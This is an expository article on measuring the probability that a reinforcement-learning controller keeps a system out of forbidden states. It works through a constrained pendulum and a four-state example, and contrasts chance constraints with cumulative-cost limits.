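# Evaluating the safety probability of learned controllers under state constraints

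## Learned controllers, state constraints and a worked example

The safety probability of a controller is the chance that the system it steers stays out of a set of forbidden states for a whole run. It is of most interest for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for them, and adjusts its parameters to raise the total score. Researchers have trained controllers this way for simulated walking robots, racing cars and balancing tasks, and many of them score very well. A controller can score well and still collide or fall, so its safety needs a separate check. One can run the controller many times and count the failures, train a second program to predict them, or look for a barrier function, a mathematical function whose limited growth puts an upper bound on the failure probability.

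### A pendulum with a forbidden angle

Take a rod with one end attached to a fixed point and a motor that can turn it. The aim is to bring the rod upright and hold it there. This is a standard test task, and Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, the documentation page for it, gives the details. At each time step the controller receives three numbers: the cosine and sine of the rod's angle, and its angular velocity. Together they describe the state. The controller answers with an action, here a torque of at most 2 newton-metres in either direction. The pendulum moves, and the controller receives the new state along with a reward,

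r = −(θ² + 0.1 ω² + 0.001 u²),

where θ is the angle from upright in radians, ω the angular velocity and u the torque. The best possible reward is 0, for a rod that stands upright and still with the motor off. The worst is about −16.3. After 200 steps the episode is over and a new one begins, from a random angle and a small random velocity.

The state must include the angular velocity as well as the angle, because a rod at 30 degrees may be rising or falling. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* says a state has the Markov property if it holds everything from the past that matters for the future. A task with this property is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. In the standard pendulum, only the starting state is random. With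 a gust of wind or a worn bearing, the same torque in the same state could lead to different next states, which T can represent.

A policy, written π, is the trained rule that maps the observed state to an action. Some policies give one action for each state, while others assign a probability to each action and then draw one. A rollout is a single run of the policy from a start state to the end of an episode, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

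Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start the pendulum well above the horizontal and require the controller to bring it upright without a full swing. They write this condition as ϑ > −0.8, which puts the limit about 46 degrees to one side of upright if ϑ is the angle from upright in radians. A condition like this, which must hold at every step, is called a state constraint. The states that violate it form the unsafe set, and all others form the safe set. The horizon is the number of steps over which the constraint must hold. Majumdar and colleagues set it to the episode length, which is 200 steps for the pendulum.

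In a related task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* limits episodes to 1,000 steps but ends them early if the pole leans more than 0.2 radians. Rollouts therefore differ in length, and a short one may be a bad sign even if its recorded states violate no other constraint, such as a limit on how far the cart may travel.

A policy on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. The same network may hold one rod upright and drop a heavier one. What has a safety probability is the closed-loop system, the environment together with the policy that steers it. The loop is closed because the state determines the action and the action helps to determine the next state. Once training is over and the policy no longer changes, the actions drop out of the description:

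P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a),

with an integral in place of the sum when actions are continuous. What remains is a rule for moving from state to state at random, and any question about safety is a question about that rule, the starting state, the unsafe set and the horizon.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) uses a distinction from control theory between the safe set and a smaller region inside it, the feasible set. A state is feasible for a given policy only if the policy goes on satisfying the constraint from there. For example, a rod one degree short of the forbidden line and falling fast toward it still satisfies the constraint, but the motor may be too weak to stop it from crossing the line at the next step. Checking only the present state can therefore miss a violation that is already certain.

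### Why a high return gives no guarantee

The reward formula for the pendulum has no term for the forbidden angle. With the rod at rest and the motor off, the reward is −0.62 at 0.79 radians and −0.66 at 0.81, so crossing the limit makes almost no difference to the reward at that moment. Crossing it can even increase the total reward. According to Majumdar and colleagues, training on this task usually produces a policy that swings the rod through a full rotation to gather momentum. That policy earns a high reward but violates the constraint.

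Subtracting a penalty for each violation is the obvious fix, but the policy with the highest return can still violate the constraint. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans and runs on a battery that is either high or low. When the battery is low, the robot can recharge, which takes one period and earns nothing, or keep searching and risk a flat battery, which gives a reward of −3 and requires a rescue. The chapter leaves the other numbers open, so suppose that a search finds 2 cans on average, takes a high battery to low half of the time, and flattens a low battery 1 time in 10. The robot can also wait for people to bring it cans, which we assume earns 1 per period. A robot that always searches then earns a long-run average of about 1.58 per period, while one that recharges whenever the battery is low earns 1.33. The policy with the highest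 return therefore never recharges, and the robot's battery goes flat once every 12 periods on average.

With these numbers, the ranking reverses when the penalty exceeds 6. The requirement "do not let the battery go flat" is not enough to determine that threshold. It also depends on the number of cans and on the transition probabilities, which the designer of a real system seldom knows. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued more generally in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that no formula turns a safety specification into the right penalty before training starts. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behavior, and too large a one may prevent the program from learning the task. They added that a penalty that works for the finished policy does not ensure safety during training.

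Rare failures make this harder because the return is an average, and an event that happens once in ten thousand runs hardly changes it unless the penalty is enormous. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the possibility of rare but catastrophic violations as one reason for treating safety as more than another reward term.

Experiments show that good performance does not ensure safety, at least on tasks that researchers designed to set reward against safety. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) includes a baseline controller trained only for reward. Its average cost, a running count of unsafe behavior, was 49 in a task where a simple robot moves to a goal among hazards, and 245 in one where a wheeled robot pushes an object. A policy trained only for reward can still be safe, since on some tasks the best way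 to earn reward lies well inside the safe set.

### Why nobody can read the answer off the policy

An engineer with the equations of motion can often work out on paper where the rod will go under a simple controller, such as a torque proportional to the angle, but not under a neural network. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes policies trained for simulated robots that were small by the standards of the field, with two layers of 64 units each. For the pendulum, with three inputs and one output, a network of that shape has about 4,500 adjustable numbers, none of which has a meaning on its own in terms of angles or safety. An episode also applies the network 200 times in a row, with the pendulum's physics in between, so a slight error in analysing one step can grow into a large one by the end.

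The second obstacle is that the transition rule T is usually unknown. Majumdar and colleagues assume this throughout, and their largest test system, a simulated humanoid, has 376 state variables. Control theory has methods that prove a system safe, but their requirements are not met here. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* that existing methods need either an explicit model of the system or an initial safe policy in a deterministic environment. Kushwaha and Biron note more generally that reinforcement learning lacks the guarantees of stability and constraint satisfaction that control-theoretic methods offer.

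Without a model, an evaluator has to rely on states, actions and next states from rollouts. Another batch of rollouts would have given a somewhat different answer, so any statement about the safety probability carries this uncertainty in addition to the randomness of the system itself.

### The training algorithms behind the published results

Many of the policies in the published experiments come from three algorithms. In their original form, all three optimize reward without accounting for constraints.

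Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues described DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the oldest of the three algorithms, in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). DDPG trains two networks together: an actor, which is the policy and outputs one definite action per state, and a critic, which estimates the return that will follow a given action. Training shifts the actor toward actions with higher estimated returns. SAC (soft actor-critic), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues described in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), also has an actor and a critic, but the actor draws its actions at random, and training maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping that randomness. Both DDPG and SAC are "off-policy" methods, which means they can reuse old data. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an "on-policy" method from Schulman and colleagues, collects a fresh batch of rollouts for each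 round of updates. It removes the incentive to change the probability of any action by more than a set fraction, for example 20 percent, in one round.

Each of them has a Lagrangian version. The designer adds a cost signal, in the simplest case 1 for every step with an unsafe event and 0 otherwise, and chooses a limit d for the expected total. Training then maximizes

return − λ · (total cost − d),

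and adjusts the weight λ along the way. While the cost is above the limit λ rises, and while it is below λ falls, though never under zero. In effect the algorithm searches for the penalty that the designer of the can-collecting robot would have had to guess. The limit applies to an expected total, however, which is a different thing from a probability of failure.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found that the cost and the multiplier λ tend to oscillate. λ keeps growing while the cost exceeds its limit, so it is too high once the excess is gone. Their PID version also takes into account the current size of the excess and how fast it is changing, which damps the oscillations. Tables of results use short names such as PPOLag, SACLag and DDPGPID for combinations of a learning algorithm with one of these two methods.

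The constrained versions can earn much less reward. In 2019 experiments by Ray and colleagues on 18 simulated tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost in excess of the limit to under 3 percent of plain PPO's, but its return fell to 24 percent of plain PPO's. Later methods have not removed the trade-off. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe methods, including PPOLag and its PID variant, and found that none was best across all tasks. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that when no violation is acceptable, existing methods either still violate the constraint or become safe by doing the task extremely badly. A policy from a "safe" method therefore needs the same evaluation as any other.

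### A system with four states

The pendulum is too complicated to work through on paper, and we don't have its true safety probability to check estimates against. A much smaller closed-loop system lets us try each evaluation method on the same numbers.

Divide the pendulum's positions into four zones. In state 0 the rod is close to upright, in state 1 it leans a little, in state 2 it is near the forbidden line, and in state 3 it has crossed it. The policy is already part of the system, so no actions appear, only the probability of each move in one step:

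| From | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

The unsafe set is {3} and the safe set is {0, 1, 2}. Every run starts at 0, and the horizon is 10 steps. State 3 has no row because the first entry into it ends the count: the run has failed, and what the rod does afterwards makes no difference. (A real pendulum would not behave quite like this, since the zones leave out the velocity. The table is the definition of the example, and the pendulum is only a way to picture it.)

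The policy is fairly good. From either of the leaning states, it moves the rod back toward upright 4 times out of 5. A typical rollout might be 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, which is ten moves with one close call and no failure. Another might be 0, 1, 2, 3, which fails after three moves. No state is strictly feasible, because the rod can reach state 3 from any of them if the run is long enough. The policy would therefore fail any requirement of certain safety, so it is more useful to state the requirement as a probability.

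We want the probability that a 10-step run starting at state 0 stays out of state 3. We can calculate it exactly from the table and compare each method's result with the exact answer. In practice, an evaluator would have the rollouts but not the table.

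## What the safety probability measures

The definition in common use comes from control theory. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, fix a policy, a start state s₀, a safe set A and a horizon of N steps, and define the safety probability as

p(s₀) = Pr( s₀, s₁, …, s_N all lie in A ).

The failure probability is 1 − p(s₀), the chance that the state enters the unsafe set at least once. Both probabilities depend on everything fixed in the definition, so "99 percent safe" means very little unless those details are also given.

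A requirement that p(s₀) be at least some value, say 0.95, is a chance constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer et al., 2022) calls a policy "K-step δ-safe" from a given state if it keeps the system in the safe set through step K with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper notes that control engineers call this condition a joint chance constraint, where "joint" means that it covers all the steps together rather than each one separately.

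### Working backwards from the last step

In the four-state example, a ten-step run from state 0 can avoid state 3 by 441 routes. We could calculate the probability of each route and add them up, but a recursion gets the same total with about thirty small sums.

Let Fₙ(s) be the probability that the system enters the unsafe set within the next n steps when it is now in state s. With no steps left, F₀(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. With n steps left and s safe, the system first moves to some state s′, with probability P(s′ | s), and then has n − 1 steps to go. By the Markov property, the route by which it reached s′ makes no difference to what follows, so its chance of failing from there is simply Fₙ₋₁(s′). Averaging over the possible next states gives

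Fₙ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · Fₙ₋₁(s′) for a safe s, and Fₙ(s) = 1 for an unsafe s.

Abate and colleagues prove this recursion and the corresponding one for the safety probability, and show that the two results always add up to 1. Schmid and Lygeros (2022) spell out the derivation in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*. They assign each state in a run the value 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, then multiply these values. The product is 1 if the whole run is safe and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the safety probability. The Markov property then lets them split the product one step at a time.

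For the example the recursion becomes three lines:

Fₙ(0) = 0.9 · Fₙ₋₁(0) + 0.1 · Fₙ₋₁(1)

Fₙ(1) = 0.8 · Fₙ₋₁(0) + 0.2 · Fₙ₋₁(2)

Fₙ(2) = 0.8 · Fₙ₋₁(1) + 0.2

The 0.2 at the end of the last line is the direct move from state 2 to state 3, where failure is certain. Starting from zeros, the three lines produce these failure probabilities:

| Steps left | from 0 | from 1 | from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
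| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2000 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.2000 |
| 3 | 0.0040 | 0.0400 | 0.2320 |
| 4 | 0.0076 | 0.0496 | 0.2320 |
| 5 | 0.0118 | 0.0525 | 0.2397 |
| 6 | 0.0159 | 0.0574 | 0.2420 |
| 7 | 0.0200 | 0.0611 | 0.2459 |
| 8 | 0.0241 | 0.0652 | 0.2489 |
| 9 | 0.0282 | 0.0691 | 0.2522 |
| 10 | 0.0323 | 0.0730 | 0.2553 |

The row for three steps is easy to check by hand. The only three-step path from state 0 to state 3 is 0, 1, 2, 3, and its probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004. The bottom row gives the result for 10 steps. Starting from state 0, the system fails within 10 steps with probability 0.0323, so its safety probability is 0.9677.

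The safe set can change during the run. Abate and colleagues point out that the recursion still works if each step has its own safe set. A designer could therefore require the rod to be within 40 degrees of upright at first and within 10 degrees later.

### One step against a whole run

From the third step onward, the column for state 0 rises by about 0.004 per step. An evaluator could therefore correctly describe this system as 99.6 percent safe per step or 96.8 percent safe per run. The gap widens over longer runs. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To reach 0.95 over the same run, the probability of failure at each step would have to be no more than about 1 in 20,000.

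*Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2025) converts between per-step and whole-run limits on the chance of a violation without assuming that steps are independent. It uses the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances. If the chance of a violation at each of N steps is at most ε/N, the chance of any violation in the run is at most ε. The ε/N limit can be much stricter than necessary, because violations often cluster in the same few runs and the sum counts each one.

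The steps of a real controller are seldom independent. In the example, the chance of failing at the next step is 0.2 from state 2 and zero from states 0 and 1, so no single per-step figure describes the system. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) gets from one step to many by compounding the worst case, so a guarantee of 1 − ε that holds at every step becomes (1 − ε)ᵏ over k steps. This bound is valid but can be very loose. In the example, the worst one-step safety is 0.8, which gives a bound of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, over 10 steps, while the true value is 0.9677.

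### How long the system has to stay safe

The safety probability from state 0 falls to about 0.43 when the same recursion is run for 200 steps, the length of a standard pendulum episode, and to about 0.015 after 1,000 steps. The average time to failure is 240 steps, and failure is certain over an infinite horizon. The policy is the same in each case, so a safety probability for a short horizon cannot be compared with one for a long horizon.

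Curi and colleagues restrict their definition to finite horizons for this reason. They give the example of a system whose next state is a fresh draw of unbounded Gaussian noise. If the safe set extends three standard deviations to either side of zero, each draw lands inside with probability 0.9973, but the chance that 1,000 draws in a row do so is about 7 percent. Widening the safe set delays the exit, but the state almost surely leaves any bounded set eventually.

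Safety for all time is possible when the disturbances are bounded. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* obtains it from a robust invariant set, a region inside the safe set that the state never leaves once it enters. The only remaining risk is that the state leaves the safe set before reaching this region. The four-state example has no such region, but states 0 and 1 would form one if the rod could never move from state 1 to state 2.

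### Which start and which policy

The bottom row of the table gives the policy's safety probability over ten steps as 0.9677 from state 0, 0.9270 from state 1 and 0.7447 from state 2. If the three starting states are equally likely, the average is 0.8798. If the requirement has to hold from every safe starting state, the relevant figure is the lowest, 0.7447.

Published work uses all of these versions. Majumdar and colleagues, whose pendulum example is the source of the forbidden angle, state their problem for a single start state. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, draw the start state at random from a given distribution, so their requirement applies to the average over start states. This average can hide a bad start state if that state is rare. If 99 percent of runs began in state 0 and 1 percent in state 2,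 the average would be 0.9655, barely lower than for state 0 alone, although one in four runs from state 2 would fail.

Abate and colleagues avoid choosing a start state by fixing a required level of safety probability and collecting all the start states that meet it. In the example, states 0 and 1 meet a level of 0.9, only state 0 meets 0.95, and none meets 0.97. Their own case is a heating system that must keep two rooms between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours while the outside temperature is 6 °C. Only one heater can run at a time, and a command to switch works as intended 8 times out of 10. The set of starting temperatures that meet the requirement shrinks as the level rises from 0.5 to 0.97, and the simulated runs that leave the temperature range began close to its edge.

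Those heating results are for the safest possible policy, not a trained one. Abate and colleagues compute them by choosing the best action at every step of the recursion instead of the action a given policy would take. This gives an upper bound on the safety probability of any policy. If the bound is 0.9 from some starting state, no training algorithm can do better from there. A high bound doesn't show that a particular network is safe, because the network may fall far below it. Papers on "reachability" often report the bound, so readers have to check whether a figure refers to the bound or to a particular policy.

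The policy also changes during training, and the safety probability of the finished policy doesn't count failures that happen before training ends. A program that trained for 1,000 ten-step episodes, and was as safe as the example policy in every one, would still fail about 32 times. These failures do no damage in a simulator, and Airaldi and colleagues regard occasional violations during learning as useful because the program learns from the penalties to tell safe behavior from unsafe. On a physical robot, each failure may require a repair. Curi and colleagues observe that the standard way of training under a cost limit generally cannot ensure safety during training.

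### A car that is safe and about to crash

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. If it is only 20 metres from a wall, it will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second even under full braking. Its state is safe because it has not hit anything yet, but not feasible because no controller can prevent the collision. The same is true of the rod falling fast toward the forbidden line.

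Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) use this situation as a test in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. The state is the distance to the obstacle and the speed, and the safe set contains every state in which the distance is not negative. To find the outer limit of the feasible set, they simulate full braking from a dense grid of distances and speeds. The limit is a curve because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

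No policy's feasible set can extend beyond this curve, and a given policy's set may be much smaller. A controller that never brakes at more than half strength needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. At that speed and 30 metres from the wall, the car's state is feasible for a controller that brakes fully but infeasible for the gentler one. Hao and colleagues tested trained policies from the same 15 start states and found that policies trained with three of the methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, broke the stopping condition from at least one of those states.

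The definition of feasible requires safety with probability 1, for all time. The safety probability extends this to systems with randomness. Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall and the controller brakes fully. The car stops in time on a dry road, but there is a 10 percent chance that the road is wet and the car needs 40 metres. The safety probability is then 0.9, so the state is neither feasible nor certain to fail. The safety probability also depends on the horizon. The table above has a zero for state 0 with two steps left, so that state is certain to stay safe over two steps but not over three.

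### Why the recursion is rarely usable

The recursion computes one number for every state. A real pendulum has infinitely many states, so the sum becomes an integral and F becomes a function with no simple formula. The usual approach is to divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as a single state, much like the four-state pendulum example but with a finer division.

Schmid and Lygeros did this for a robot that has to cross a 50 by 50 metre room to one corner without touching a wall. They divided the floor into one-metre squares, allowed 18 headings, and simulated each combination of square and heading 1,000 times to estimate where the robot would end up, for a total of roughly 45 million simulated moves. In a comparison of grid sizes on a laptop, 20 steps of the recursion took 4 seconds with a grid of 25 by 25 points and 90 seconds with one of 100 by 100.

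That robot has only two state variables. With 100 values per variable, the pendulum's angle and angular velocity give 10,000 cells. A pole on a cart has four variables and needs 100 million cells, and the number of entries in the table of moves between cells is the square of that. For the simulated humanoid with 376 variables, the number of cells would have 753 digits. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) puts the practical limit of such methods at four or five dimensions, unless the system has special structure to exploit.

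Replacing the grid with a smooth approximation can save memory. Schmid and Lygeros tried sums of bell-shaped functions, but these tended to give more optimistic results than the grid, and a safety estimate should err on the low side. The finest version also took 5,355 seconds, about 60 times as long as the finest grid. For larger systems, neural networks can learn an approximate solution to the recursion, but its error is hard to bound.

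The recursion also needs the transition probabilities, a difficulty that a faster computer would not remove. An evaluator who lacks them can estimate them from data, as Schmid and Lygeros did from their simulator, but the data can easily miss rare transitions. A transition that happens once in 10,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. The estimated table then contains a zero where the true value is small but positive, and the recursion gives an exact answer for a slightly different system. Estimating the safety probability directly from runs of the controller avoids the table.

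### Two probabilities in one statement

A result based on data often comes with two probabilities, as in "safe with probability at least 0.95, at confidence 0.999". The 0.95 means that, over many future runs, the system should stay in the safe set at least 95 percent of the time. The 0.999 describes the reliability of the evaluation procedure. If many evaluators each applied the same procedure to fresh data, at least 999 in 1,000 would reach a true conclusion, and unrepresentative data would mislead the rest.

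The true safety probability in the four-state example is 0.9677, so "at least 0.95" is true and "at least 0.98" is false at any confidence level. If evaluators each watched 100 runs, about 4 in 100 of them would see no failures, and some of those might report 0.98 as a lower bound. The confidence level limits how often a procedure produces a false bound like this. Collecting more data can raise the confidence or bring the bound closer to the true value, but making the controller safer requires changing the policy or the environment.

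Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, distinguish confidence over the data from the probability that the system stays safe. In PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", "probably" refers to the data and "approximately" to the small failure probability that remains. They assume that the equations of motion are known but the disturbance distribution is not, and that the evaluator has a finite sample of past disturbances. With confidence at least 1 − δ over that sample, if their procedure accepts the system, the system stays safe for k steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

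That guarantee is conditional, so a procedure that rejected every system would satisfy it but be useless. The confidence level therefore has to be considered together with how often the procedure accepts a system. The guarantee also holds for each start state separately. With three start states and a δ of 0.001 for each, the chance of misleading data for at least one of them could be as high as 0.003. With infinitely many start states, adding the δs gives no useful limit.

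The inner probability sometimes covers more than safety. In *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for producing policies with statistical guarantees, a run counts as bad if it violates a safety constraint or if its total reward falls below a declared minimum. A guarantee of 0.95 there implies a safety probability of at least 0.95. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the inner probability is over unseen tasks, such as floors that differ in how often a robot slips. A policy could do well on 95 percent of such floors and badly on the other 5 percent every time, which is a different risk from failing on 5 percent of the runs on every floor.

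Inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. Chen and colleagues, Curi and colleagues, and Majumdar and colleagues write δ for the accepted failure probability. Wu and colleagues and *SMC-ES* write ε for that and use δ for the probability that the data lead to a wrong conclusion. Airaldi and colleagues also write ε for the accepted failure probability, but they call it a "confidence level" and use β for the uncertainty from sampling. A statement that a policy is safe "with δ = 0.05" could therefore mean that 1 run in 20 may fail, or that 1 evaluation in 20 may be wrong.

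## Why a limit on average cost does not fix the safety probability

Most methods for safe reinforcement learning limit an average, not a probability. They use a constrained Markov decision process, which is an ordinary one with an added cost c, here 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe one. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_N ] ≤ d.

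This is a cumulative-cost constraint, the kind that the Lagrangian algorithms enforce. A chance constraint is a condition on whole runs instead:

Pr( s₀, s₁, …, s_N all safe ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If d and δ are both zero, the two conditions agree, because the average number of unsafe steps is zero only when the probability of a run with an unsafe step is zero. Otherwise a policy can satisfy one condition and violate the other.

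### Two policies with the same average cost

Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps. Policy A stays safe in 99 of every 100 episodes and spends 100 steps in the unsafe set in the other one. Policy B spends one step in the unsafe set in every episode.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 1% | 100% |
| Unsafe steps in such an episode | 100 | 1 |
| Average unsafe steps per episode | 1 | 1 |
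| Safety probability | 0.99 | 0 |

No value of d admits A and excludes B, because both have an average cost of 1. If A's bad episodes each had 150 unsafe steps, its average would be 1.5, and a limit of 1.2 would exclude A and admit B. In general, if an average of one step in 1,000 is unsafe, the failure probability can be anywhere from 0.001 to 1. It is 0.001 when one episode in 1,000 is unsafe from start to finish and the rest are safe.

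Chen and colleagues object to cumulative limits because every run can contain a violation as long as the total stays within the threshold. This makes an average the wrong measure for a car, where the first collision does the harm. An average is still the right measure when harm builds up over time, as with wear on an overheated bearing, which A and B would damage equally.

Some guarantees for cumulative limits hold with a stated probability, so they are easy to mistake for chance constraints. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, but that probability is over the randomness of the learning process. The guaranteed property is still a limit on expected cost, which policy B would satisfy with d = 1.

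Part of this literature uses "chance constraint" in a wider sense. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) both limit the probability that the total cost of an episode exceeds a budget. With a budget of zero, this limit constrains the safety probability. With a budget of one unsafe step, policy A exceeds the budget in 1 percent of episodes and policy B never does, which reverses their ranking by safety probability.

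### Getting a chance constraint from a cumulative limit

Defenders of the cumulative approach have a good reply, which is that a suitable cost and threshold do imply a chance constraint. Let Uₜ be 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A run fails if at least one Uₜ is 1, and the union bound gives

Pr( at least one Uₜ = 1 ) ≤ Σ Pr( Uₜ = 1 ) = E[ Σ Uₜ ].

The last step holds because the average of a variable that is always 0 or 1 equals the probability that it is 1. The right-hand side is the expected number of unsafe steps, so setting its limit d to δ keeps the failure probability at or below δ.

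*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) proves this in terms of the average fraction of safe steps. If that fraction is at least 1 − δ/(N+1), the policy is safe for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. This constraint has the same form as an expected return, so standard algorithms can handle it. The more obvious threshold of 1 − δ is too low. Every policy that meets the chance constraint also meets that threshold, but so does policy B, which violates the chance constraint even though its steps are safe 99.9 percent of the time.

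To ensure that the stricter problem has a solution, Paternain and colleagues assume that some policy is safe with probability at least 1 − δ/(N+1). For δ = 0.05 and 1,000 states, this minimum probability is 0.99995. For tasks that never end, their guarantee covers only steps up to a time chosen in advance. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) still lists solving the infinite-horizon problem without conservative approximations as an open challenge.

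Discounting weakens the argument. Many algorithms multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1, so late violations count for less. In the four-state example, a run ends when the rod crosses the line. If crossing has a cost of 1, the expected total cost equals the probability of failure, 0.0323. With γ = 0.9, the expected total falls to 0.0167, so a policy that fails in more than 3 percent of runs would pass a limit of 0.02.

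Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out the size of this effect. They allow a cost of δ/(N+1) per step and discount both the costs and the allowance. A violation at step t then has weight γᵗ, which is never less than γᴺ, so dividing the discounted total by γᴺ gives at least the true expected count. Dividing the allowance by the same number gives

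failure probability ≤ δ · κ(γ), where κ(γ) = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻ᴺ) / (N+1).

Without discounting, κ is 1 and the original guarantee holds. Mestres and colleagues use γ = 0.99 in their experiments, which makes κ about 30 for an episode of 500 steps and about 2,300 for one of 1,000. Their failure limits of 0.1 and 0.05 then become upper bounds of about 3 and 115 on a probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway. Dividing the allowance by κ restores the guarantee but makes the constraint stricter by the same factor.

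### What the stricter limit costs

By the union bound, keeping the expected number of unsafe steps per episode at or below 0.05 ensures that at most 5 percent of episodes fail. Policy A averages 1 unsafe step per episode, 20 times that limit, even though only 1 percent of its episodes fail. To meet the 0.05 limit with 100 unsafe steps in each failed episode, it could fail in at most one episode in 2,000.

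The expected number of unsafe steps is the failure probability multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in a failed run. A limit on this number is therefore an exact limit on the failure probability if the system leaves the unsafe set after one step, but a very strict one if the system gets stuck there. In the four-state example, if the rod enters state 3 and stays there for the rest of the ten steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.144. This exceeds the limit of 0.05, even though the policy's failure probability is 0.0323.

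Chen and colleagues show that the best policy under the chance constraint earns at least as much return as the best one under the stricter union-bound limit, and at most about λδ more. Here λ is the rate at which the best return would rise if one relaxed the stricter limit slightly, so little return is lost when λ is small. In their test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and at equal levels of safety the policies trained on the whole-run probability generally earned more.

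The overcounting disappears if each failed run incurs the cost only once. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) ends the run at the first unsafe state, assigns that state a cost of 1, and does not discount. A run's total cost is then 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, so the expected total equals the failure probability, which is 0.0323 in the example. A cumulative-cost constraint can therefore express a chance constraint exactly. The gap between the two comes from counting every unsafe step and from discounting, not from averaging.

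### Training on the safety probability itself

Charging once per run amounts to scoring the run with an indicator G, which is 1 if every state was safe and 0 otherwise. To train on it, an algorithm has to know how the safety probability changes when the policy's parameters θ change. Chen and colleagues derive this gradient. The probability of any particular run is a product of the start-state probability, the transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on θ. Since the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, the product becomes a sum and the other factors vanish:

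∇ Pr(run is safe) = E[ G · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The transition rule T no longer appears, so an algorithm can estimate the gradient from rollouts alone. Each safe run makes the policy more likely to repeat the actions in that run, while a failed run adds nothing to the estimate.

The signal is hard to learn from both early and late in training. An untrained policy may fail in every run, so G is always 0 and the safety term never changes the policy. Later, when perhaps one run in 1,000 fails, a batch of 100 runs has a 90 percent chance of containing no failure. All the runs then have the same weight, and the batch holds no information about which actions are dangerous. When a run does fail, G does not show which action caused the failure. If a run goes wrong at step 150, the 149 earlier actions get no credit, however sensible they were. Even for a simple navigation task, with a point robot,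 five obstacles and 20-step episodes, Chen and colleagues trained for 250,000 episodes.

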